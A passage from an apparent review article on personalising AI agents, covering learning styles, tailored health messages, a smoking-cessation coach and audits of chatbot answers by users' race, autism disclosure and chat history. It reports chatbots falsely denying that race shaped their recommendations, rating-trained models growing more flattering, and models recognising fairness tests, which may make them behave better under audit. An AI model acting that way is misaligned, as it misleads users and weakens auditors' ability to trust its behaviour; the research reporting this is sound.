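An agent that learned each user's preferred manner from first-day ratings would therefore give many people a warmth they would enjoy less over the following weeks. People are also poor judges of whether an agent has adapted to them. Among users whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cold version rated theirs.

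### Training a model on one person's ratings

Putting a user's profile in the prompt is a crude way to adapt, and a model trained on that user's own choices might do better. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots' answers two years earlier. The experiment took a single sitting of about 52 minutes, so it cannot show whether any benefits last, but it separates what individuals like from what people in general like.

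Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model with eight billion parameters. The second was the same model trained on everyone's earlier ratings, and the third was trained on those ratings with a method that also learned about each person. The fourth was given a description of the user in its prompt.

The individually trained model represents user *u* by a block of numbers, eᵤ, which takes the place of ten words at the start of the prompt:

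eᵤ = V · wᵤ.

V is a set of components shared by all users, and the weights in wᵤ set how much of each component to use for this person. Training adjusts V, wᵤ and the model together. A person with few ratings can therefore benefit from patterns learned from other users, and the developer does not have to name any groups.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the model trained on everyone's ratings 4.33 points above the ordinary model and the individually trained model 5.78 points above the ordinary model. Three-quarters of the individually trained model's improvement therefore came from learning what people generally like. Learning about the individual added 1.46 points, a small but significant gain. The model with a description of the user scored 3.61 points below the ordinary model, mostly because it wrote shorter answers. Participants found it more acceptable for a model to learn from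 ratings and preferences they had given it than from traits or behaviour it had inferred (74.2 against 52.5 out of 100).

Training on ratings also made the models more flattering and more relationship-seeking, by about half a point each on ten-point scales. People gave higher ratings to answers with more of either quality. In the four-week trial, most of the initial appeal of relationship-seeking wore off. The trained models' 1.46-point advantage might also shrink, and only a trial with repeated sessions could show by how much.

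### Learning styles

For decades, teachers have matched lessons to a supposed trait, the pupil's learning style. According to the theory, people differ in the form of teaching that works best for them. In its most popular version, "visual" learners should get pictures and "auditory" learners should listen. A tutoring agent could easily ask pupils for their style and adapt to the answer.

*Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) sets out what a proper test of matching teaching to learning style requires. Researchers must sort learners by style, randomly assign learners of each style to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same final test. The results support matching only if the best method for one style differs from the best method for another, a crossover that any kind of matching needs.

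In a literature of several thousand articles, Pashler and colleagues found only one study that might meet these conditions. Sternberg and three co-authors reported in 1999 that gifted high school students did better on two of three kinds of assessment when a psychology course suited their strongest ability. But the relevant groups contained only 112 of the 324 students, and the researchers had removed outliers without explaining why.

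Better experiments found no benefit from matching lessons to students' learning styles. Massa and Mayer (2006) wrote two sets of help screens for a computer lesson on electronics, one with extra text and one with diagrams. They measured students' styles in nearly 20 ways, and students did not learn more from the matching screens on any of these measures, although those who said they liked pictures tended to choose them. Pashler and colleagues noted that researchers had never tested many versions of the theory.

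Later meta-analyses differ on whether matching lessons to students' learning styles helps. *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis* reports no overall improvement from matching. *Is it really a neuromyth?* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2024) combined 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found that matched lessons raised results by an average of 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57).

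That average does not establish a crossover, in which each group does better with the lesson matched to its style. In one of the 21 studies, auditory learners scored 2.58 standard deviations higher on a delayed test after the auditory lesson than after the visual one. Visual learners also did better with the auditory lesson, by 1.47 standard deviations. Averaged across the two groups, matching shows a benefit of about 0.56, even though giving everyone the auditory lesson would have produced better results.

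Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger looked separately for crossovers, in which learners of at least two styles each do better with instruction matched to their style. They found crossovers on 11 of 42 learning measures (26%), but they counted any difference above zero. If matching had no effect, about 25% of comparisons between two styles would show a crossover by chance.

The evidence is also weak. All 21 studies lasted a single session, and only five met the reviewers' standards. Part of the gain may come from students' expectations. In one experiment, researchers gave students false results from a learning-styles test. Students did better when the lesson matched the style they wrongly believed they had, but matching it to their real result made no difference. A tutoring agent that told a pupil "you're a visual learner, so here's a diagram" might produce the same effect with a randomly chosen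 label. It might also convince the pupil that reading is not for them.

Even if the gain is real, teachers can get as large a gain without sorting learners. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger cite a gain of 0.32 standard deviations from dividing a lesson into short sections that learners work through at their own pace, and one of 0.70 from pairing pictures with speech instead of printed text. Favourable reports of learning styles persist partly because some trials use weak comparisons. *The Learning Styles Neuromyth Is Still Thriving in Medical Education* describes a trial that found a significant benefit from materials in the learner's preferred style (d = 0.06). The trial's control group had only text, so the new materials might have helped all learners equally.

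A language model can cheaply write a lesson in four formats, which removes the old objection that matching lessons to learning styles takes too much of a teacher's time, but does not make matching more useful. To show that a tutor built on such a model should adapt to learning styles, researchers would still have to run the test that Pashler and colleagues described, preferably with an exam some weeks after the lessons.

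### What the learner already knows

Pashler and colleagues do accept that the best teaching depends on what a person already knows, because new learning builds on it. A pupil who can't yet find a common denominator needs to see one worked out, while a pupil who can should move on to harder fractions. Each would learn less from the other's lesson.

A tutor does not need to adapt to every effect of prior knowledge. According to Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, students who know little about a subject tend to gain more from pictures in a text than other students do. If they don't harm the better-informed students, the tutor can show everyone the pictures.

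Knowledge is a state rather than a trait, since a good lesson changes it. A stored profile of a pupil's knowledge therefore goes out of date quickly, but mistakes in it are also easier to find. If a tutor wrongly treats a pupil as a beginner, the pupil will get the next few problems right and the tutor can correct itself. A tutor that wrongly treats a pupil as a visual learner gets no such signal, because the pupil will probably learn something from the diagrams anyway. It would have to try other formats and compare results over many lessons to discover the mistake.

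### Tailored health messages

Health researchers have tested computer-tailored messages on a much larger scale. *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* summarises a 2010 meta-analysis by Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi of 88 studies with 106,243 participants. In the studies of breast cancer screening, 56% of people who received tailored messages had mammograms at least every two years, compared with 50% of the control groups. This means that about one more person kept up with screening for every 17 who received tailored messages, which is a useful result for such a cheap intervention.

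"Tailored" here covers more than adapting to personality. *Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum* describes an earlier meta-analysis by Noar and colleagues, in which the programmes variously used people's current behaviour, demographic facts, and factors from psychological theories of behaviour. A letter mentioning that your last mammogram was in 2006 is tailored in this sense, and it would be more useful to you than one adapted to your level of extraversion.

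It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from tailoring. *A Systematic Review of Randomized Controlled Trials* concludes that programmes on diet and exercise generally have small effects and that the evidence rarely extends beyond three months. The effects appeared mainly in comparisons with people who received nothing. Researchers may design tailored programmes more carefully than the leaflets they replace, so a well-written leaflet for everyone might work as well.

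Evidence for adapting a health agent to personality is even weaker. *Personality-Adaptive Conversational AI for Emotional Support* (2026) describes an agent that estimates a user's Big Five traits after every message and adjusts its manner to suit them. A language model rated the agent as meeting the user's "personality needs" every time, while an ordinary agent met them 8.3% of the time. But the tone and relevance of its answers were no better than the ordinary agent's, and all 20 conversations were with simulated users with extreme levels of all five traits.

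Simulated users are a poor substitute for patients. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they picked the same favourite model as the real person 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Each participant's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

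### Choosing how to persuade smokers

Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2022), in *Addressing people’s current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm*, tested adaptation to states and traits in the same experiment. More than 500 daily smokers who were thinking about quitting had up to five short sessions with Sam, a text-based virtual coach. In each session, Sam proposed a small task to prepare for quitting or for becoming more active, such as ranking one's reasons to stop smoking. Sam then appealed to expert opinion, to other people's behaviour or to the user's own commitment, helped the user make a plan, or made no attempt to persuade. At the next session, users rated the effort they put into the task from 0 to 10.

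Sam chose its persuasive strategies at random for the first two sessions. After that, one of four algorithms chose them. The simplest used whichever strategy had produced the most effort on average. The second used the best strategy for people in the user's current state, which was one of eight defined by three yes-or-no features: whether users wanted to do the task, felt they needed to, and had something to remind them.

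The third algorithm also considered how a strategy might change the user's state. It scored strategy *a* in state *s* as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + 0.85 × E[V(s′)],

where r is the average immediate reward (calculated from effort), s′ is the user's next state, and V(s′) is the score of the best strategy in that state. The factor of 0.85 makes later rewards count for less. Albers and colleagues give the example of a woman who wants to exercise but has no running shoes. Suppose that telling her where to buy some produces 4 points of effort this week and makes 8 possible next week, while suggesting a walk produces 6 this week and 4 next week. Over the two weeks, the shoes score 4 + 0.85 × 8 = 10.8 and the walk scores 9.4, although the walk looks better at first.

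The fourth algorithm did the same calculation but gave more weight to data from people who resembled the user in Big Five scores and in how close they were to becoming physically active. The table shows the average effort for the tasks from each session.

| What the algorithm considered | Session 1 (random) | Session 2 (random) | Session 3 (algorithm) | Session 4 (algorithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
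| Average success only | 5.55 | 5.49 | 5.49 | 5.59 |
| Current state | 5.54 | 5.20 | 5.20 | 5.46 |
| Current and future state | 5.48 | 5.40 | 5.32 | 5.88 |
| Both states and similarity to others | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.29 | 5.11 |

Overall, more complex algorithms did not increase effort. Albers and colleagues put the probability that they did at 0.39. In the last session, effort was lowest in the group whose algorithm included personality, 0.77 points below the group whose algorithm used only states. With about 130 people in each group and a standard deviation of 3, that gap is about the largest that chance would be likely to produce, and the two groups had been almost level in the previous session. This is weak evidence that including personality did harm, but the trial gives no sign that it helped.

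One possible reason is a shortage of data. The whole study produced 2,366 persuasive attempts, or about 59 for each combination of the eight states and five options. An algorithm that relies mainly on similar people has even fewer to learn from.

Albers and colleagues are more optimistic, because effort tended to rise more between the third and fourth sessions with the complex algorithms. Among people who found the tasks interesting and relevant, the probability of a larger rise was 0.96. But in the same group, the probability that these algorithms produced a larger gain over the random sessions was only 0.20, so much of the late rise may have been recovery from a poor third session.

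### Did states or traits carry the benefit?

The same data allow a more direct comparison between state features and user characteristics. In *Persuading to Prepare for Quitting Smoking with a Virtual Coach*, Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2023) predicted each person's effort, on a scale from −1 to 1, from data on everyone else. With the three state features, the average error was 0.41. With the three most informative of 31 characteristics measured before the first session, it was 0.45. Those three were conscientiousness, smoking status and how close the person was to becoming physically active. Replacing two of them with how involved people felt in the tasks and whether they saw themselves as physically active reduced the error to 0.43. However, Albers and colleagues measured involvement only after the last session, too late for Sam to use it.

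States therefore predicted effort modestly better than traits did. Knowing a user's state may still not help Sam choose a strategy, because someone who already wants to do a task will probably work at it whatever Sam says. In simulations, choosing the best strategy for each state raised effort over time. But Albers and colleagues used the same data to work out the best strategies and to run the simulations, which tends to exaggerate the benefit, and the randomised comparison found no clear gain.

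Adapting what an agent proposes may matter more than adapting how it persuades. In *Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies*, Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2025) gave 542 smokers randomly chosen activities meant to build the skills and knowledge that experts consider necessary for quitting. They used the results from five sessions to simulate different ways of choosing activities. Choosing based on the skills and knowledge smokers had already built improved the simulated results by up to 22%, and considering which skills smokers believed would be useful added another 13%.

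The coach in these simulations is much like the tutor that checks whether a pupil can add fractions. It finds out what the person can do, proposes something that is missing, and has a reason to ask again next time. Smokers' beliefs about how useful the tasks were mattered because people put little effort into tasks they think are pointless, and short attempts to change those beliefs had only small effects. It is still unknown whether a coach that chooses tasks this way would help more people stop smoking, since the participants were only preparing to quit.

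## Audits: how answers change when a user's group is revealed

Trials like the one with smokers can show whether adaptation helps people, but they need volunteers and take weeks. Audits are faster and don't need volunteers. Researchers send a language model requests that differ only in a cue about the user, such as a name or a statement of race, and compare the answers. A program can send hundreds of thousands of requests, so researchers can measure tendencies that no single user would notice.

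### What an audit can show

Economists audited employers long before anyone audited chatbots. They sent out fictitious job applications that were identical except for the applicant's name and counted the replies. An audit of a language model has the same logic. The auditor sets a cue C and leaves the rest of the request alone, so the average effect of the cue is

E[Y | do(C = c₁)] − E[Y | do(C = c₀)],

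where Y is a feature of the answer that the auditor can score, such as a recommended salary. If the difference is too large to be chance, the cue caused it.

An audit that signals a user's group through a cue, such as a name, measures the effect of the cue, which may not be the effect of the group. Many Americans would guess that a man called Tyrone is Black, but they might also guess his age and social class, and a model could respond to any of these.

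An effect is also not necessarily a harm. A student who says she is Black may be glad to see historically Black colleges on her list. To show harm, the auditor needs either a reason why everyone should get the same answer, as when a tenant asks whether a landlord has broken the law, or evidence about which answer serves the user better.

The size of the effect matters too. With 500,000 independent requests per group, a difference of 0.2 percentage points between two rates near 50% is statistically significant. Large audits can therefore find significant differences that hardly any user would experience.

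### Universities and neighbourhoods

Kantharuban and colleagues measured how a user's race, stated or implied, affects chatbots' recommendations. They generated about 120,000 requests for advice on American universities or on neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, and sent them to seven chatbots, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini. They also varied details such as budgets and test scores to make race less likely to stand in for wealth or ability.

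Some requests stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black"). Some only implied it, by mentioning things that people associate with a racial group, and others used the grammar of a dialect. The rest gave no cue. The researchers then used government statistics to calculate the average share of the user's group in the recommended places:

mean share = (1/|R|) × Σ (members of the group in r ÷ all people in r),

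where R is the list of recommendations and the sum runs over each place r on it. If a chatbot suggests three neighbourhoods whose populations are 10%, 20% and 60% Black, the mean share for a Black user is 30%.

Stating a race had the largest effect. Associations had a smaller but consistently significant effect, and dialect had a minimal effect that was only sometimes significant. The associations were strong cues, however, because the researchers had asked each model to list things it linked with each race and then edited the lists. The chatbots were reacting to their own stereotypes, and what real students mention about themselves would often reveal less about their race.

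Dialect also changed the reasons chatbots gave. When students described the same worries about cost in different dialects, chatbots wrote more about part-time work if the dialect suggested the student was Black, and more about lenient admissions if it suggested the student was Hispanic.

The answers given without any cue suited White users best and were roughly the same as the answers White users got. The neighbourhoods GPT-4o recommended were on average 39.2% White when the request contained no cue about race and 39.3% White for White users.

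The researchers next asked each chatbot whether race had influenced its recommendations. The table gives the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the chatbots recommended.

| Chatbot | No cue about race | Black user, influence denied | Black user, influence admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |
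| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |

The chatbots usually admitted that race had influenced their answers when a Black user had stated their race, but at most 7.7% of the time when the request only implied it. Their denials were often false, although the shifts they denied were much smaller than the ones they admitted. For Black users, the difference between the middle column and the first was largest for Gemini, at 6.5 points. GPT-4o Mini showed almost no difference on universities.

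A chatbot's reply to such a question is newly generated text, so it may not reflect what produced the recommendations. A newer audit of seven models, *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), reports that they slightly favoured doctors whose names suggested a woman or a member of a minority, but never mentioned this in their explanations. These names belonged to the doctors rather than the users, but in both cases asking the model would not have revealed the influence.

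A high mean share of Black residents does not make a recommendation good, even for users who want their race considered, because the suggestions can leave out the neighbourhoods where most Black residents live. For users who said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B suggested neighbourhoods that were home to only 7.8% of the three cities' Black population, while Gemini's suggestions covered more than half.

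### Advice to people who say they are autistic

In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) audited the advice that six language models give to users who disclose autism. They took 12 stereotypes of autistic people from earlier research, such as being introverted, obsessive, dangerous or uninterested in romance, and wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options for each. In the introversion dilemma, coworkers invite the user for drinks after a long day, and the user asks whether to join them or go home and rest. Each model then wrote 20 variations of each dilemma, making 120 per stereotype.

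Before testing disclosure, the researchers checked whether each set of dilemmas could measure the stereotype it was meant to measure. If a model gives the same advice to users who say they are introverted and users who say they are extroverted, its answers cannot show whether it associates autism with introversion. The stereotyped trait significantly changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Most audits skip this check and rely on the researcher's judgement of whether a difference in answers reflects a stereotype.

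The models then answered every dilemma ten times with a statement such as "I am autistic" and ten times without one. Including the tests of traits, this produced 345,000 responses. Disclosure significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations. The researchers measured the size of each change as

gap = |P₁ − P₀| ÷ max(P₁, P₀),

where P₁ and P₀ are the proportions of answers that recommend a given option with and without disclosure. Claude 3.5 Haiku told users to decline social invitations 74.4% of the time if they disclosed autism and 15.5% of the time if they didn't, so the gap is (74.4 − 15.5)/74.4 = 0.79. The table shows the four kinds of dilemma in which disclosure had the most consistent effect.

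| Dilemma | Advice became more likely to favour | Largest gap | Models with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social invitation | Declining | 0.79 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 6 of 6 |
| Something new or a familiar favourite | The familiar favourite | 0.73 (DeepSeek-V3) | 6 of 6 |
| Going on a date | Staying at home | 0.40 (Llama 4 Scout) | 5 of 6 |
| Confronting someone | Letting it go | 0.20 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 5 of 6 |

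The gap is a relative measure, so a rise from 5% to 10% counts as much as one from 50% to 100%. Across the six models, disclosure made advice to decline a social invitation about 2.4 times as likely, and the increase was also large in absolute terms.

Stereotypes explain only part of this. If the models simply assumed that autistic users had the stereotyped traits, disclosing autism should have changed their advice most on the dilemmas where the trait itself changed it most. The two effects were correlated in some cases, such as Gemini's advice on choosing between something new and something familiar (0.60), but the average correlation for each model was only between 0.01 and 0.33. Noise probably weakened the correlations somewhat, because ten answers per dilemma give only a rough estimate of a proportion. Still, the models' advice on dating and confrontation changed without closely following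 the traits, which suggests that the models are generally more cautious with anyone who says they are autistic.

The audit compared disclosing autism only with disclosing nothing, so it cannot show whether this caution is specific to autism. Users who mention diabetes or a recent house move might also get more advice to stay in and rest. A comparison with an irrelevant disclosure could test this.

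### Affirming or infantilising

To find out whether the change was harmful, Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65. The interviewer was also autistic and told them so. Participants saw charts of how disclosure had changed the models' choices, with a model's explanation beside each chart, and then compared full answers written with and without disclosure.

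Participants disagreed about the cautious advice. One woman appreciated it because she did not want anyone to push her into something "that would lead to burnout". Another participant said it keeps you safe but is "not helping you be you". When a model discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, one woman was furious and said such advice could do real damage, while a man thought it made some sense in that situation. Some people found the advice helpful for one dilemma and patronising for the next, so an agent could not determine when to give cautious advice from a record of who likes it, even if that record were correct.

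On style, several participants liked that answers to autistic users were more specific and gave them definite things to do. But some answers struck participants as clinical, including the one that prompted the remark about Spock in the paper's title.

Explanations made people respond more favourably. One participant assumed from a chart that the model was being condescending, but changed her mind after reading an explanation that cited concern for the user's comfort. Such reactions are weak evidence that the advice was good, because a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer, as the audit of universities and neighbourhoods showed.

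Nearly all the participants, including some of the harshest critics, would still disclose autism when asking for advice about other people. Some would rather describe the relevant traits than give the label. With eleven participants, the interviews cannot establish how common each reaction is. The researchers also chose the examples, and two participants had never used a language model. The interviews do show that the same change in advice can suit one autistic person and hold back another, which the audit alone could not have revealed.

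In other settings, disclosure may have less effect on the substance of advice. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that stating an LGBTQIA+ identity in a mental health question changed the framing of the answer more than the recommendations. Some answers brought up social rejection or emotional vulnerability when the question had mentioned neither. For example, a user who asks how to sleep better might get sound advice along with unwanted speculation about social rejection.

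### Lessons written for a label

Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, tested how labelling a student affects the explanations that models write or choose. They gave models a subject and one characteristic of a student, such as "low-income" or "Christian", and asked for an explanation suited to the student's experience and prior knowledge. In some tests the model wrote the explanation, and in others it chose from several levels of difficulty. The study used more than 17,000 explanations and 27 characteristics.

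The label changed both the difficulty and the content of the explanations. GPT-4o used apples and oranges to explain exchange rates to a low-income student, but assumed that a high-income student might be involved in international business. It told a Christian student that plumbing is a way to look after the resources God has provided.

The effects did not always follow the usual stereotypes. GPT-4o chose harder texts for disabled students than for other students, but wrote simpler explanations for them. A school that audited only one of these tasks could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

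Weissburg and colleagues report the most bias for income and disability and the least for race and sex, but their scores do not establish that order. The formula subtracts the average for a set of characteristics, such as all the income levels, and divides by the spread within that set. Every set therefore ends up with the same spread, whether the original differences amounted to five school grades or a twentieth of a grade. The examples are better evidence than the scores that the labels matter.

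The task also made stereotyping more likely, because the models had to judge a student's prior knowledge from the label alone. A good human tutor would ask what the student already knew, which none of the 27 labels specified.

### Guesses from topics and chat histories

Most users do not start a conversation by listing their characteristics. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested whether models infer these characteristics from what users talk about. They built 14,000 template-based conversations in which a simulated user asked for advice on food, drinks, hobbies or teasing by friends. In some conversations, every topic was one people associate with a particular group.

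The researchers then tested which group each of three small models rated as most likely for the user. They inserted the start of a sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and measured the probability the model assigned to each ending. They also trained simple classifiers to predict the user's group from the model's internal activity.

All three models made guesses based on stereotypes, especially about gender and race. For some groups, these guesses overrode what users had said about themselves. If a user introduced himself as a man and then discussed clothing design, the model could infer that he was a woman. The test users fit a stereotype six times in a row, which few real users would do, so the effect should usually be weaker in practice.

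In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) instead used 8,011 real conversations from 1,396 people whose age, sex, ethnicity and other characteristics were on record. After each conversation, they added a question whose answer should not depend on the user's group, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom or what salary to ask for. In some fields, the models' answers to more than half the questions differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men.

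The differences were small, however. The largest average salary gap was just over $400, or about half a percent of an $80,000 offer. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to each answer, so a question could count as sensitive even if nearly every user would have received the same answer. With a threshold of p < 0.05, about 5% of questions would also count as sensitive by chance.

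The result also may not be an effect of identity, because the researchers could set which chat came before the question but not who had written it. People from different groups may discuss different things, and some mention their identity outright. The models could have been responding to the subject of the chat, the user's style or a stated identity, and the title's phrase "the way you talk" describes only style.

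### Different cues for the same group

Two studies from January 2026 found that conclusions about how a model treats Black users often depend on whether the cue to the user's race is a name, a statement or a chat history. If a model has a fixed way of treating Black users, that treatment should appear with all three cues.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues to a user's group in seven models. For each cue, they tested for differences by gender, race and age in eight kinds of task, which made 24 tests. When users stated their group, answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 tests. This fell to 9 with human chat histories and to 1 with a name in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). An audit that used only names would therefore have missed most of the differences that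 appeared when users stated their group.

The direction of the effect could also change. Models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to users who said they were older, and told them to see a doctor more than 10 percentage points more often. In the audit by Kearney and colleagues, older people's chat histories led to lower salary recommendations and less advice to see a doctor. This may be because models associate a stated older age with experience and failing health, while an older person's chat history may contain little that suggests either.

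In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and the law to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models. They signalled race through names, African American English, chat histories or a direct statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, one cue indicated an advantage for Black users and another a disadvantage, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. A single cue disagreed with the majority of cues on the direction of the effect 32.4% of the time. Some of these reversals may be between two very small effects, which can be detected with so many prompts.

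Weeber and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between answers under different cues, while Tonneau and colleagues found much lower ones, because the two studies correlated different things. If a model says yes to one question and no to another under nearly every cue, its answers will agree across cues even if the cues have nothing in common. Tonneau and colleagues removed this agreement by subtracting the answer the model gave without any cue.

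They then found that the changes different cues produced for the same racial group had an average correlation of about 0.66. When the type of cue was the same but the race differed, the correlation was about 0.98. The type of cue therefore affected the answers more than the race it signalled. For example, adding a note with the user's name might change the answer in much the same way whether the name is Tyrone or Todd.

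### Why the cues disagree

One reason is that models often fail to recognise cues. Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race. The table shows how often two of the models guessed correctly when the prompt contained a cue that the user was Black.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Name | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% |
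| Chat history | Under 2% | Under 2% |

A model's stated guess may not match the information in its internal activity, but these figures make it unlikely that chat histories affect advice mainly by revealing race.

Cues also change other features of a prompt. Chat histories made the prompts harder to read, by a standard measure based on word and sentence length, and dialect made them easier. Reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and topic. OLMo 2, the third model, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers to dialect and standard English differed by 4% to 8%, the largest dialect differences of any model.

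*It's How You Ask* (2026) found something similar for gender. It tested messages written in styles associated with women or men and signed with female or male names, in every combination. The style affected the answers more than the name did.

A model can disadvantage a group without stereotyping it, if stereotyping is defined by beliefs about groups. If a model recommends a lower salary because a message has short sentences, it has not attributed any trait to Black people. But if Black users write that way more often, they still lose money. Removing race from the user model would not help them, because the model never used it.

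### Which earlier claims this weakens

Kantharuban and colleagues' finding that dialect has the weakest effect holds for the racial make-up of recommended places, but not for advice in general. In the larger study of advice on health, salaries and the law, dialect shifted answers in a different direction from most other cues in six of nine combinations. The results are compatible. A model has to connect dialect with race before dialect can lead it to recommend a Black neighbourhood, but different wording alone can change its legal advice.

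Different cues give different results, which also makes it harder to generalise from studies that found no effect of names, including in real chats. A name is a weak cue, and a model that ignores it may still respond to a user's stated group or way of writing. The study of lessons stated the student's characteristic every time, so its results probably exaggerate the effect on students who never mention theirs.

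The autism audit is less vulnerable to this problem. Autistic people do tell chatbots that they are autistic, and the audit tested the effect of that disclosure, so the statement did not have to represent other cues. The result may not apply to people who describe their traits instead, or whose autism a model might infer from their writing.

The claim weakened most is that models change their advice because they infer the user's group from a chat history. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) repeated the test by Kearney and colleagues with three models, including the recent Qwen 3.6. They recorded the answer a user would receive instead of its probability. Among the significant differences, the largest gap between any two groups was $882.70 for salaries and 4.86 percentage points on the other topics, which is at most two or three answers out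 of 50.

The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess users' characteristics from their chats. It did better than always guessing the largest group on only two of the seven characteristics, gender and English proficiency. Models that can barely infer a user's group from a chat are unlikely to be tailoring their advice to it.

### Audits of newer models

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests. The models judged job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White ones on a five-point scale. When the models ranked four applicants, being listed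 first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 of a place, at least as much as any effect of race.

The result for names in hiring is good news, because after adding more data the researchers could rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than about a twentieth of a place in the ranking. Their estimates for loans and emergency care were too imprecise to rule out penalties of the size earlier research reported. The people being assessed were also applicants rather than users, so the study provides little evidence about how the same models would answer someone who discloses autism.

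It also raises a doubt about audits themselves, because a model that recognises a test might behave better in it than it does elsewhere. When the models saw the same CV under four names, they ranked all four equally every time, and in 89% of cases they said, unprompted, that the request was a test of fairness or bias. They also ranked the CVs equally when only a hobby differed, so the ties may just be the right answer for identical applicants. When the researchers hid the comparison among CVs of varying quality, the models mentioned a test only 2% of the time. Most audits of advice show the model one version of a request at a time, which is probably less obviously a test than four copies of the same CV.

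When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions as a check, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants, but the two groups had received different files. When the researchers compared the same files, the new wording changed the gap between the groups by an estimated 0.02 points at most. An audit must change only the cue to the user's group, which is impossible with real chat histories.

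The content of a user's earlier conversation may affect answers more than the user's group does. In the 2026 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual chat histories, more than 20 times the largest gap between groups. The topic of the chat was the best predictor of the answer. Two users who asked about the same job with the same qualifications could get different figures if one had been discussing a job search and the other had been planning a holiday. An audit that reported only group averages would miss most of that difference.

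## Tests of whether models follow the individual or the group average

Audits compare the answers that different users receive, but they rarely record what those users think. To find out whether an adapted answer fits the person who gets it, researchers need that person's own views, which surveys can provide. A researcher can give a model a few facts about a survey respondent, ask it the survey's questions, and compare its answers with the respondent's.

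### How an average can hide a bad fit

Suppose Ana and Ben have the same age, education and occupation, and each rate the importance of four things from 1 to 10. A model answers the same questions, first with no information about them and then with each person's demographic profile. Because their profiles are identical, it gives the same answers for both. The figures are invented.

| | Family | Work | Religion | Politics |
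|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Ben | 9 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Median of their group | 9 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Model without profile | 7 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Model with profile | 9 | 7 | 8 | 4 |

Zhong and colleagues use two measures that give different pictures of this case. Individual alignment is the correlation between a person's answers and the model's, calculated across the questions and then averaged over people:

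alignment = average over users of r(M, H),

where M is the model's list of answers for a user and H is the user's own list. The profile raises Ana's correlation from 0.14 to 0.99 and lowers Ben's from 0.93 to 0.47. Average alignment rises from 0.53 to 0.73, although the model has gone from nearly right about Ben's religion to five points wrong.

Homogenisation means that answers for different members of a group become more alike than the members are. Zhong and colleagues measure it by the proportion of users for whom

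‖M − G‖ < ‖H − G‖,

where G is the list of the group's median answers and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between two lists. In other words, they count the people whose own answers are further from the group's centre than the model's answers for them. Ana is 2.6 from the centre, Ben is 5.2, and the model with the profile is 1.0, so the homogenisation rate is 100%. Without the profile the model is 5.0 from the centre and the rate is 50%. The measure counts Ana, whom the profile helped, in the same way as Ben, whom it harmed.

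### Seven models and 1,000 survey respondents

Zhong and colleagues took 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey, an international survey of views on subjects such as religion, work and government. They used 55 questions, five on each of 11 topics. Each profile listed a respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In one condition, the models received a short conversation about careers or investments instead of a profile.

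The table gives alignment, then the homogenisation rate, averaged over six ways of grouping people. For conversations, the two alignment figures are for careers and investments.

| Model | Alignment, no information | Alignment, profile | Alignment, conversation | Homogenised, profile | Homogenised, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486, 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
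| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527, 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593, 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
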